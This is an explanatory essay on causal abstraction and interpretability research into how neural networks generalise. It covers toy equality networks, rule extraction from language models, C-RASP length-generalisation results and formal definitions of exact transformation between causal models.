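# Causal abstraction and how neural networks generalise

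## What would explain how a neural network generalises?

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a small causal model is an accurate simplification of a larger one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) lists weather patterns, human brains and artificial neural networks among the systems that researchers have analysed with it. The theory gives a precise meaning to the claim that a neural network made up of thousands or billions of numbers works through a handful of readable steps. If such a claim is true, we might also be able to use it to predict what the network will do on inputs that nobody has tried. We don't yet know whether we can, or whether a plain rule about inputs and outputs would work just as well.

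### Networks, training and new inputs

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another, layer by layer. The input might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each unit in the next layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. A common choice, ReLU, keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. The results are the layer's activations, which become the input to the layer above, and the activations of the last layer are the output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the notation $\mathbf{a}^{(0)} = \mathbf{x}$ for the input, $\mathbf{a}^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(\mathbf{a}^{(l-1)})$ for the computation at layer $l$, and $\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{a}^{(L)}$ for the output after $L$ layers. Language models have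 more complicated layers, but the same formulas cover them.

The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. A training algorithm runs the network on examples with known answers and measures how wrong the output is. It then uses backpropagation to work out which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. After many such steps, the outputs on the training examples are mostly right. Nobody writes down a method for the task, so the finished network solves it by some method that its makers don't know.

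Generalisation is what a trained network does on inputs that were not in its training data. Developers usually estimate it by holding back part of their data and scoring the network on that part. The held-back examples come from the same source as the rest, so they are in-distribution inputs. An out-of-distribution input differs systematically from the training data, as when a network that learned to transcribe audiobooks has to transcribe voice messages. Researchers call this change of source a distribution shift.

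A toy case shows why a network's behaviour before the shift does not determine its behaviour after it. Suppose a network takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. In every training example, $x_2$ is 0 and the right answer is $x_1$. The functions $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ and $g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 5x_2$ both fit the training data perfectly, but on the new input (1, 1), $f$ gives 1 and $g$ gives 6. Neither more training data of the same kind nor a held-back test set would distinguish between them.

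Ordinary training could produce a case like this. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, point out that backpropagation never changes a weight from an input unit that stays at zero throughout training, so the weight keeps its random starting value. The 5 in $g$ could be such a starting value, and a second training run might leave a −2 in its place. The problem is worst when every object has its own input unit, because a new object then switches on a unit whose weights training never changed.

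Large networks show the same thing. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports on six copies of one speech model, trained with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training). Their word error rates spanned 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobook recordings, but 8.57 on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The pattern was milder in a larger model, where the rates across three seeds spanned 0.06 points on the audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. This happens because several solutions fit the training data, and the random choices in training determine which one a network learns. The term for this is underspecification, which *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) describes as similar validation accuracy combined with possibly large differences out of distribution.

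Statistical learning theory's theorems about generalisation bound the error rate on new data from the same distribution as the training data. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) note in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that no guarantees exist for out-of-distribution data in the general case. Researchers who study mechanisms instead try to work out what answer a particular network will give on a particular kind of input, and what steps produce that answer.

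Mechanistic interpretability pursues this second question. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines it as work on the mechanisms underlying neural network generalisation. The survey proposes that we understand a network's decision-making if we can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling the network. By this standard, knowledge of a mechanism could count as understanding if it let us control a network, even if it didn't let us predict the network's behaviour well.

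### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables together with an equation for each variable that depends on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the idea with a gas grill:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob, the gas level and the flame run from 0 (off) to 3 (high), the meat from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done), and the remaining variables are 0 or 1. We can draw the model as a directed graph with an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation contains it. Gas level and Igniter both have arrows into Flame, so they are Flame's parents.

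An intervention overrides one equation and leaves the others unchanged. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. If the flame is then forced to 1 by some outside means, the meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because effects travel only along the arrows. Someone who only observed a low flame might infer that the knob was low, but someone who had forced the flame down could not. Equations that correctly predict the effects of interventions therefore carry more information than a table of correlations.

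A neural network fits this definition. Its variables are its activations, the parents of an activation lie in the layer below, and the weights determine the equations. An experimenter can overwrite any activation and let the rest of the computation run. Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and manipulate these variables with perfect precision, which nobody can do with weather, brains or economies. So in one sense a complete causal explanation of every network already exists, but it is useless to a human reader. People want a much smaller causal model (the high-level model) that is still true of the network (the low-level model).

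A causal model of a network is different from a causal model of the world that produced its data. For example, a network might estimate how well done meat is from photographs of grills. The grill equations describe how the scene in the photograph came about. The network's computation begins at the pixels and may contain nothing that corresponds to the flame. It might instead use the colour of the meat or the smoke. Turning down the real flame changes the meat, then the photograph, then the output, whereas overwriting an activation may change the output but doesn't change the meat.

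Each subject has its own research. Researchers in causal representation learning, as Joshi and colleagues describe it, generally assume that hidden variables $\mathbf{c}$ in the world produced the observations by an unknown process, $\mathbf{x} = g(\mathbf{c})$, and look for conditions under which $\mathbf{c}$ can be recovered from the data. The Stanford AI Lab's overview of ways to explain AI models likewise separates interventions on the process that generates the data from interventions on a network's internal states. Causal abstraction, when used to explain a network's mechanism, concerns the internal states. A network can predict the world well without copying the world's causal structure, so a correct model of the grill can at best provide hypotheses about the network.

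### One task and three descriptions of a network

Much of the work on causal abstraction uses the same small task, hierarchical equality. Given two pairs of objects, the task is to decide whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, also holds within the second. The answer is yes for (A, A, B, B), where the objects match in both pairs, and for (A, B, C, D), where they match in neither. It is no for (A, B, C, C), where they match only in the second pair.

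The psychologist David Premack introduced a version of the task, which has been used to test abstract thought, in 1983. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, report that humans and chimpanzees can do it, two-year-olds can do it only with some symbolic help, and pigeons have not shown success. Some researchers argued that neural networks would never generalise properly on such tasks. The task suits that argument because sameness does not depend on which objects are involved, so a network that has only memorised its training objects should fail on new ones.

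A network needs the objects to be numbers. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) specifies a version of the task in which each object is a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, the input is sixteen numbers, and the output is true or false. The relational-reasoning experiments of Geiger and colleagues also used random lists, and none of the test objects had appeared in training. Networks with two hidden layers (layers between input and output) learned the task, but needed more than 20,000 examples to reach top performance. Networks with one hidden layer needed nearly 100,000. These networks generalised to new objects, which answers the old objection. The result is still in-distribution in the statistical sense, because the new objects were random lists of the same sort as those in training.

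A trained network is hard to read, so it helps to start with one that someone built by hand. Geiger and colleagues give an example in their paper on computational explanation, with a single number for each object, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer subtracts within each pair, in both directions:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),$$
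$$h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3).$$

At least one of $h_1$ and $h_2$ is always zero, so their sum is the size of the difference in the first pair. Call it $p$, and call the corresponding sum for the second pair $q$. The second hidden layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(p-q)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(q-p)$, $p$ and $q$, and the output layer combines these into

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|p - q| - 0.99\,(p + q)\big).$$

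(The printed weights omit the minus sign before 0.99, which the network needs to work.) An output of zero means the two relations are the same, and a positive output means they differ. Suppose for now that every object is a 0 or a 1. If both pairs match, $p$ and $q$ are 0 and so is $y$. If exactly one pair matches, $y$ is 0.01. If neither matches, the sum inside the brackets is −1.98 and $y$ is 0 again. The network is right on all sixteen possible inputs.

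The shortest description of this network is a rule that it outputs yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. A rule-based account like this specifies which output follows from which conditions on the input. It doesn't describe how the network computes the output, and anyone can check it without examining the network's internals.

The causal graph is a stronger description. It has four input variables, $A_1$ to $A_4$, and two intermediate variables, $B_1$ and $B_2$. $B_1$ is 1 if $A_1$ equals $A_2$ and 0 otherwise, $B_2$ does the same for $A_3$ and $A_4$, and the output $C$ is 1 if $B_1$ equals $B_2$. If we use this graph to explain the network, we claim that something inside the network corresponds to $B_1$. Here the pair of activations $h_1$ and $h_2$ corresponds to $B_1$, because they are equal when the first two objects are the same and unequal otherwise.

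An intervention can test the claim. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches, the second doesn't, and the network correctly outputs 0.01. We then replace $h_1$ and $h_2$ with the values they would take if the first pair were (1, 0), without changing the input. In the graph, this corresponds to forcing $B_1$ from 1 to 0, so $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree and $C$ becomes 1. In the network, $p$ becomes 1, $q$ is still 1, and the output drops to 0, which also means "same relation". Roughly, the graph is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions always have matching effects.

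No such test applies to the rule, and the rule does not distinguish one graph from another. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) considers two rival graphs for the same task. One has a single intermediate variable for whether the first pair matches. The other has a single intermediate variable for the identity of the first object, and all the comparing happens in the last step. Both graphs give perfect answers, so behaviour alone is not evidence for one over the other.

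The remaining description is the circuit, a subgraph of the network's components and connections that recovers most of its performance on a task. In the hand-built network, the circuit consists of the 24 connections with nonzero weights, out of 36 possible connections between adjacent layers. In a large language model, the circuit for one task might be a small part of the whole, and finding it is a research problem in itself. The circuit description adds that the comparison works by subtraction in both directions and that the network uses the same few units for any input objects. Sharkey and colleagues describe such shared computation as the supposed source of generalisation in deep learning.

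All three descriptions agree as long as the objects are zeros and ones. On the input (0, 1, 0, 0.001), neither pair matches, so according to both the rule and the graph the relations are the same. But the network's output is about 0.008, which means that they differ. This happens because, when $p$ is larger than $q$ and neither is zero, the sum inside the brackets in the formula for $y$ is $0.01p - 1.99q$, which is positive whenever $p$ is more than 199 times $q$. The graph had passed every test on the original inputs, including tests by intervention, but it predicts this failure no better than the rule does. One could repair either description by restricting it to differences of comparable size, but the threshold of 199 comes from the weights.

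The graph explains another sort of failure better than the rule does. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who solves the task with shapes in the first pair and faces in the second, and who then sees arrows in place of the faces. If the child's method is the graph with $B_1$ and $B_2$, success depends on whether arrows get the right values at $A_3$ and $A_4$. If they don't, and $B_2$ comes out wrong, the final answer is wrong too, whatever the first pair contains, because changing $B_2$ always changes $C$. The rule also leads us to expect success with arrows, but it doesn't predict the pattern of errors if the child fails. The graph's advantage depends on $B_2$ being the same variable for arrows as for faces. The paper raises this worry about trained networks too, since a search for a causal variable may find one that exists only on the narrow range of inputs used in the search.

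## How far do rules describe what networks do?

The equality task had only one obvious rule. More often, several rules fit the training data equally well, and picking one means predicting what the network will do on new inputs.

### Two rules for forming a question

English speakers turn "The zebra does chuckle" into "Does the zebra chuckle?" by moving the auxiliary verb to the front. "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" has two auxiliaries, and speakers move the one that belongs to the main verb, producing "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" A learner with the simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary would produce "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" The two rules agree whenever the main verb's auxiliary comes first.

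McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, used this ambiguity to test which rule a network follows. They trained recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time, on sentences from an artificial grammar with a 75-word vocabulary. No question in the training data distinguished the two rules. The researchers then tested the networks on sentences that did, and looked at the first word of each output. For most models, that word was one of the two auxiliaries more than 98% of the time, so two short rules together described almost all of the first words these models produced.

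Which rule a network learned depended on details that have no obvious connection with grammar. A design called the GRU, with one type of attention (a mechanism that gives later steps access to earlier words), moved the main auxiliary in a median of 78% of cases across 100 training runs. The LSTM, a closely related design, did so in 5% with the same attention. This seems to be partly because a GRU keeps its internal values between −1 and 1, which makes it harder to count words and so to track which auxiliary came first. Bounding the LSTM's values in the same way raised its share from 5% to 43%. For a third design, the share ranged from 17% to 90% among networks that differed only in their random seed. Only networks built around the correct parse tree of each sentence mostly followed the grammatical rule both on this task and on a second one about verb tense.

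Later work looked at the data instead of the architecture. According to *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), models tend to adopt the hierarchical rule when the training data contain many sentences with one clause embedded in the middle of another. The diversity of the data also affects whether a model memorises, behaves unstably or settles on a general rule.

These rules describe one decision well but the rest of the networks' behaviour badly. McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word because most of their models rarely produced the full sentence either rule required. The models cut sentences short and confused similar words. Researchers also have to test a particular network on a sentence where the two rules give different answers to tell which one it follows, though they have looked for earlier signs in attention patterns.

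### Adding by rule or from similar cases

A network might also depend on training examples that resemble the new input instead of following a general rule. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) proposed a test for this in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*. Removing sums similar to the new one from the training set should make a network fail if it depends on them, but should matter little if it has learned the rules of addition, provided that the remaining sums cover everything the rules require.

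Their main experiment used all the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, about 10,000. They withheld a square block of 441 sums in which both numbers ranged from 40 to 60, and trained the language model GPT-2 on the rest. It answered correctly near the edges of the square but failed in the middle, where no training sum was close by. When they withheld sums at random instead, GPT-2 reached 100% accuracy, even though it trained on 70% of the sums rather than more than 95%. The failures appeared wherever the researchers placed the square, and also in modular addition, addition in base 9 and a linear function of two numbers. They disappeared when the side of the square shrank from 20 to 10, because every withheld sum then had a close neighbour in the training set.

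The researchers next trained the model to write out the addition digit by digit before answering, a technique called a scratchpad. This changed the shape of the holes. The model could now do 42 + 43, but it failed on 47 + 48. Every pair of numbers in the forties lies inside the withheld square, so no training example adds 4 and 4 in the tens column. The model could still learn 4 + 4 = 8 from the units column. But the units column never receives a carry, so the training data never included 4 + 4 + 1, the step that 47 + 48 requires. The model could combine small steps it had learned, but it could not supply a step it had never seen.

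It is less clear how much we can infer from this about any one network, because the researchers removed data and trained again, so they were comparing two different networks. The network trained on data with a gap learned a method that didn't extend across the gap. The network trained on the random split might have used the same method, a general procedure, or a mixture of many partial heuristics. Hu and colleagues define case-based reasoning by this sensitivity to missing data, and do not assume that the network literally looks up stored examples.

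They also found a way to make the rule-based description true. They put a short Python program for column addition into the prompt, and trained models to quote the line they were applying and to write down the new value of each variable. Llama-2-7B, trained this way on numbers of up to five digits, got 91.1% of nine-digit sums right, compared with less than 40% for the scratchpad. GPT-3.5 needed only 100 training examples to exceed 95% on twelve-digit sums. The remaining mistakes were easy to locate. The models chose the right line of the program each time, but occasionally carried it out wrongly, for example by removing two digits from a list instead of one. The rule "it adds correctly" could not have located that error, whereas the written record of intermediate values did. (These are all older models, so the results concern how training on a narrow range of sums generalises, and not whether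 current systems can add.)

### Rules extracted from language models

Nobody chose the candidate rules for ordinary language in advance, so researchers have tried to extract them from data or from a model's weights. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, asked how often simple statistics of the training text match a language model's predictions. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Each of Nguyen's rules takes up to the last seven tokens and keeps some, ignores some and replaces others with a wildcard. The resulting pattern $\alpha$ gives the next token $t$ the probability

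$$R_\alpha(t) = \frac{\#\{\alpha t\}}{\#\{\alpha *\}},$$

which is the number of times that $t$ followed the pattern in the training data, divided by the number of times that anything did. For a story that continued "Roxy loved to climb", the model's guess after "loved to" was "play". So was the guess of a rule that kept "loved to" and the full stop before the sentence, with a wildcard in place of the name.

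For a model with 160 million parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights) trained on simple children's stories, the best-matching rule had the same top prediction as the model for 79% of tokens. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%. Those rates are high for rules that don't use grammar or meaning. On the stories, agreement stayed about the same as model size increased from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

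But Nguyen picked the best-matching rule separately for each token, after seeing what the model had predicted. With one fixed procedure, which always uses the longest stretch of recent text that occurs in the training data, agreement falls to 56.7% on the stories and 43.9% on Wikipedia. These lower figures better measure how well the rules predict. Nguyen himself says that the rules describe the model's predictions one at a time, and that an explanation would have to specify in advance which rule applies and why. He did find that when five training runs on differently shuffled data gave similar predictions for a piece of text, some rule usually fitted those predictions well, even if the text was rare. The rules fit worst where the runs disagree, which is also where it would be hardest to predict what a new network would do.

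Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, took their rules from the weights. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, an attention head gives each position in the text a weighted average of information from that position and the earlier ones. The researchers broke the input and output of each head in GPT-2 small into features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that tends to become active for a recognisable kind of text, and an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of them. They then looked for three kinds of rule:

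- A skip-gram rule raises an output feature when one thing appears earlier and another appears now. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".
- An absence rule lowers the feature when some other item is present.
- A counting rule depends on how often something has appeared.

The weights show how strongly a head attends from one feature to another and whether the attended feature raises or lowers the output. Friedman and colleagues ranked up to 10,000 pairs of input features for each output feature and kept the most important. Around 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe a majority of the features well, but the rules worked less well in later layers. The evaluation was also fairly easy, because half of the test cases were the texts that activated a feature most strongly and the other half were texts that didn't activate it at all. It left out texts that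 activated the feature more weakly.

The absence rules are more interesting, because people tend to miss them when they interpret a feature by reading texts that activate it. One feature seemed to mark the end of web addresses, with a rule that "://" followed later by "com" activates it. But if "twitter" also appears in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and the feature's activation weakens. The researchers tested this kind of effect in the first layer by adding distracting words to the start of texts, and the feature's activation fell as they added more copies. Their estimates of the share of features with such exceptions range from over a quarter to a majority. A list of skip-gram rules that omits the exceptions would therefore be wrong on some new inputs, but including them makes the list longer.

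### Programs that predict performance on longer inputs

The most successful rule-based accounts are short programs. They address length generalisation, where a network trained on short inputs has to handle longer ones of the same type. This is a good test because longer inputs are out of distribution in a simple, measurable way.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed that a transformer is likely to generalise to inputs longer than those it was trained on if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to represent the solution at all input lengths. The solution must be a simple program in RASP-L, a small language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. The training data must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on short inputs. RASP-L has no loops, since a transformer has a fixed number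 of layers. Its programs may compare positions in the input or step from one to the next, but they can't do arithmetic with them.

The researchers wrote simple programs for four tasks: counting from one number to another, finding the most common item, sorting, and copying a list without repeats. Transformers trained on these tasks generalised to inputs longer than those in training. When the training sequences for counting had a maximum length of 60 or more, the transformers were almost perfect at lengths up to 150. Ordinary addition, copying a list with repeats, and parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even) had no simple program, and transformers failed to generalise to longer inputs on all three. On addition and parity, they did no better than chance once the input was five tokens longer than in training.

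A stronger test is whether the theory predicts the effect of changing a task. Addition becomes easier to program if the answer starts with the last digit, because each carry is then available when the next step needs it. With this change, and letters marking which digits belong together, most networks trained on numbers of more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers. They succeeded even on sums with the longest possible chain of carries, where networks that wrote the answer in the usual order failed. A running tally similarly helped networks generalise to longer inputs on parity. On the task of finding the most common item, a scratchpad that no short program could compute made the results worse, although it would look helpful to a person. RASP-L had correctly predicted all of these results without anyone examining the networks' internal workings.

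The first version of the theory was informal, so nobody could prove that a task had no program. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) made it precise in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, using a language called C-RASP. A C-RASP program is a list of lines that each compute either a truth value or a whole number at every position of the input. A truth value comes from checking which symbol is at the position, combining earlier truth values with "and" or "not", or comparing two numbers. A number comes from counting the positions so far where some truth value holds, or from adding, subtracting or choosing between earlier numbers. The output is the last truth value at the last position.

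One of their examples checks whether a string of a's and b's contains "ab". Here is the program at work on the string "baaba":

| Line | What it computes at each position | b | a | a | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of a's immediately before | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Is line 1 at least 1? | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | Is this a b, and is line 2 "yes"? | no | no | no | yes | no |
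| 4 | How many times has line 3 been "yes" so far? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Is line 4 at least 1? | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The final entry in line 5 is "yes", so the program accepts the string. None of the five lines depends on the string's length. An attention head that focuses on the previous position can implement line 1, and one that spreads its attention evenly over the text so far can implement line 4.

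Huang, Yang and colleagues proved that such programs guarantee length generalisation for an idealised learner. The learner sees the right answers for all inputs up to half of some maximum length, and chooses the simplest transformer that fits them, by a particular measure. If a suitable program exists, this measure limits the learner to a finite number of algorithms. Each wrong algorithm gives a wrong answer at some length, so once the training inputs are long enough to rule out all the wrong ones, the learner will choose a transformer that is right up to the full length.

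Real training is less tidy than the theory, but the predictions held. The researchers trained transformers on 8 algorithmic tasks and on 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. Training inputs had lengths up to 50 and test inputs up to 150. The researchers found a C-RASP program for 13 of the languages and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalised to longer inputs on the 13 and failed to on the four. One of the failures was on a task that looks trivial, deciding whether the last letter other than e is a b in strings made of a, b and e. LSTMs do well across these languages, so the programs capture something specific to transformers. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) notes that C-RASP also makes finer distinctions than theories of what transformers can express in principle,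 because those theories count some tasks as possible even though length generalisation fails on them.

In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) found an efficient algorithm that decides whether a regular language has a C-RASP program. They tested transformers on 125 languages, with training lengths up to 50 and test lengths up to 500. On languages that have a program, accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths. On the others, it collapsed soon after those lengths. The theory distinguishes even languages that look almost alike. For example, one language consists of repetitions of "ab" and "bbaa" in any order and another of repetitions of "ab" and "aabb", and transformers length-generalise on only one of them.

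These predictions are about tasks, and they hold for networks whose training went well. Yang and colleagues searched over network sizes for each language, tried up to 1,000 random initialisations to get five runs that were perfect at the training lengths, and plotted the best of those. The existence of a program therefore indicates what a transformer can learn, but two networks trained on the same task may still differ, and C-RASP can't be used to tell which has learned the general solution.

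There is also no general way to calculate how long the training inputs must be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that the required length grows faster than any computable function. A formula for it would let us decide whether any two C-RASP programs accept the same strings, which no algorithm can do. The same paper gives an exponential bound for a restricted version of C-RASP that matches transformers whose numbers have fixed precision. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) therefore treats full C-RASP as too broad for such bounds and derives them for fixed-precision transformers. These worst-case results don't explain why networks often length-generalise quite quickly in practice. Even so, *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes C-RASP as the most predictive account of length generalisation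 that its authors know of.

### What a bare rule leaves out

The rule "accept any string that contains ab" gives the same answers as the five-line program. But nothing in the rule corresponds to lines 1 to 4, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if one of those lines had a different value.

This matters because other programs give the same answers. Suppose we change line 1 to count all the a's so far, not just one immediately before. Line 3 is now "yes" at every b that has an a somewhere before it. If a string of a's and b's has a b anywhere after an a, it must also have a b directly after an a. So both programs accept the same strings of a's and b's, at every length, and no test on such strings could distinguish them.

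An intervention could. On the string "abb", line 3 of the original program is "yes" only at the second position. In the new program it is "yes" at the second and the third. If we force line 3 to "no" at the second position and let the rest run, the original program counts zero and rejects the string, while the new one still counts one and accepts it. The programs also come apart on a new kind of input. Given a third letter that is neither a nor b, as in "acb", the original program rejects and the new one accepts. A network that had learned the second method would break the rule here, and someone who knew only the rule would have had no warning. (This assumes that the network treats "c" as a neutral letter. As with the unused input units of the last section, its response to a symbol that never appeared in training could be arbitrary.)

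A defender of rules can reply that this example undermines the contrast it was meant to illustrate between rules and causal models. Each line of a C-RASP program is a variable computed from earlier ones, and we have just intervened on one of them, so the program is already a causal model. Even a bare rule is a minimal causal model, with the inputs as parents of the output and no intermediate variables. On this view, rules and causal models differ only in how many intermediate steps they include.

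The reply seems right about the form of the two descriptions, but people use them to make different claims. Zhou and colleagues call their conjecture phenomenological, meaning that a short program predicts success whether or not the network's weights resemble it. Someone who offers the same program as a high-level model of the network also claims that particular activations carry the values of the program's lines.

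In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tested the stronger claim on small transformers. They first rewrote each network as an equivalent program, with a variable for every path through its layers. The rewriting is exact if layer normalisation, a rescaling step in the network, can be replaced by a fixed linear step. Such programs can be enormous, so they then replaced parts with constants and dropped those that made little difference to the output. Where possible, they also swapped learned operations for simple ones from a library. They counted the short program as a success if it agreed with the network on at least 90% of inputs.

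The method translated a one-layer network that finds the most common character into a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network for the same task into one of 16,201,616 lines. Simplification reduced both to the same kind of three-line program, which counts each character and outputs the one with the highest count. The method worked on all eight algorithmic tasks, and 9 of the 14 formal languages, for which networks generalised to longer inputs. It failed for every network that didn't generalise this way. This fits the idea that networks succeed on longer inputs because they contain a short general program, though the failures on the other five languages show that the method can also fail on networks that do generalise. In one of these cases, it failed because the network's layer normalisation could not be made linear.

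This is much better evidence about mechanism than a match in outputs, since each remaining variable corresponds to a known path through the network. The pruning tests show that the discarded parts are largely unnecessary, but they don't show what happens when a kept variable takes the value it would have on another input. The hand-built equality network passed that kind of test. The extracted programs also have an advantage over circuits, which usually describe the computation for one template and one input length. In a copying task, a circuit would need connections from every position where the relevant item might be. A program replaces all of these with one operation that finds the matching item at any length.

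### Four criteria for a fair comparison

If rules and causal models lie on one scale, comparing them has to include measuring the benefits and drawbacks of the extra steps. Four criteria cover this: accuracy on new inputs, the share of inputs covered, the length of the description, and correctness under intervention.

An explanation is accurate on new inputs if it correctly predicts what the network does, including its mistakes. The rules of addition, for example, poorly describe a network that can't add 50 and 50. The new inputs should include kinds that weren't used to find the explanation, and whoever offers the explanation must commit to its predictions before seeing the network's answers. Nguyen's 56.7% figure meets this condition, but his 79% figure doesn't.

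The share of inputs covered matters because an account can be made more accurate by leaving out hard cases. McCoy and colleagues could describe nearly all of the first words that their networks produced, but few of the complete sentences. A single average can also hide failures on hard cases. If a network were wrong on all 441 sums in the withheld square and right everywhere else, the rule "it adds correctly" would still hold for about 95.6% of the sums, but for none of the withheld ones, which were the only new kind.

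Measuring description length guards against accounts that just list every input and output, which would be perfectly accurate but explain nothing. The length has to include everything the account needs to work. For a list of rules, that means the exceptions and the procedure for choosing which rule to apply. Picking the best of Nguyen's several hundred rules takes about nine bits per token if all of them are equally likely, and the 79% figure doesn't include those bits. For a causal model, the length has to include the translation between the model's variables and the network's activations, which may be far more complicated than the model.

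Correctness under intervention is the share of internal changes whose effects the account predicts correctly. A bare rule makes no such predictions, so it should get no score rather than a failing one. A program can be scored once someone has specified which activations correspond to its lines. This criterion may be the most important of the four for anyone who wants to repair or control a network. But a good score can't make up for worse predictions on new inputs when the question is how the network generalises. Experiments are needed to find out whether accounts that do well on one also do well on the other.

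## What is a causal abstraction of a network?

Before we can score a high-level model on interventions, we have to specify which changes inside the network correspond to which changes in the model. This was easy for the hand-built equality network, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ corresponded to $B_1$. The theory of causal abstraction defines the conditions any such correspondence must meet. Researchers developed several of its basic definitions using examples about cholesterol, elections and the weather rather than neural networks.

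### Exact transformation

Researchers once thought total blood cholesterol was an important cause of heart disease. But when experiments changed it through diet, higher cholesterol led to more heart disease in some experiments and less in others. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) traces the conflict to a bad choice of variable. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which makes heart disease more likely, and HDL, which makes it less likely. Suppose one diet adds 20 units of LDL and another adds 20 units of HDL. Both raise total cholesterol by 20 units but have opposite effects on heart disease, so an equation that uses only total cholesterol can't predict the effects of both diets correctly.

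Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a condition that rules out such conflicts. We can predict the high-level result of a low-level intervention in two ways. We can intervene on the detailed model, run it, and translate the final state into high-level terms. Or we can translate the intervention and run the high-level model with it. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if both ways always give the same result.

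To put this in symbols, write $\mathcal{L}$ for the low-level model, $\mathcal{H}$ for the high-level model, $\mathcal{L}_i$ for the low-level model after intervention $i$, and $\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)$ for the values that all its variables then take. The function $\tau$ translates states and the function $\omega$ translates interventions. The condition is

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

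for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ translates. (This is the version for models without randomness, which suits neural networks. The original compares probability distributions over states.) Every high-level intervention must also translate at least one low-level intervention, and $\omega$ must preserve order. If intervention $j$ does everything that $i$ does and more, then $\omega(j)$ must include everything in $\omega(i)$. This lets us use the high-level model to work out what happens when we add one intervention to another, such as removing a second light bulb after the first.

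Beckers and Halpern (2018) showed in *Abstracting Causal Models* that this condition is too loose. In one of their examples, two models have the variables $X_1$ and $X_2$. $X_2$ always equals $X_1$ in the copying model, while the two variables are independent in the independent model. Suppose we allow only interventions on $X_1$ in the copying model, and only interventions that set both variables to the same value in the independent model. If we pair "set $X_1$ to 0" with "set both to 0", each model is an exact transformation of the other, although $X_1$ causes $X_2$ only in the copying model.

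The trick lies in the free choice of $\omega$, so Beckers and Halpern derive $\omega$ from $\tau$ instead. A low-level intervention translates into a high-level one only if the states it leaves possible translate into exactly the states that the high-level one leaves possible:

$$\tau\big(\{\text{low-level states that agree with } i\}\big) = \{\text{high-level states that agree with } \omega(i)\}.$$

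In the example, $\tau$ leaves every state unchanged, so "set $X_1$ to 0" can only translate into itself, which rules out the false match. They also require every high-level state to be the translation of some low-level state. Otherwise a high-level model could contain parts that correspond to nothing in the system.

### Constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern also describe an election with 99 voters and two advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for each vote. The high-level model divides the voters into three groups of 33, such as young singles, whose members respond to the advertisements in the same way, and has a variable for each group's vote total. Running an advertisement is an intervention in both models. Forcing all 33 votes in a group also has a high-level counterpart, but forcing only voter 3 to vote yes does not, because it leaves the other 32 votes in the group's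 total unfixed.

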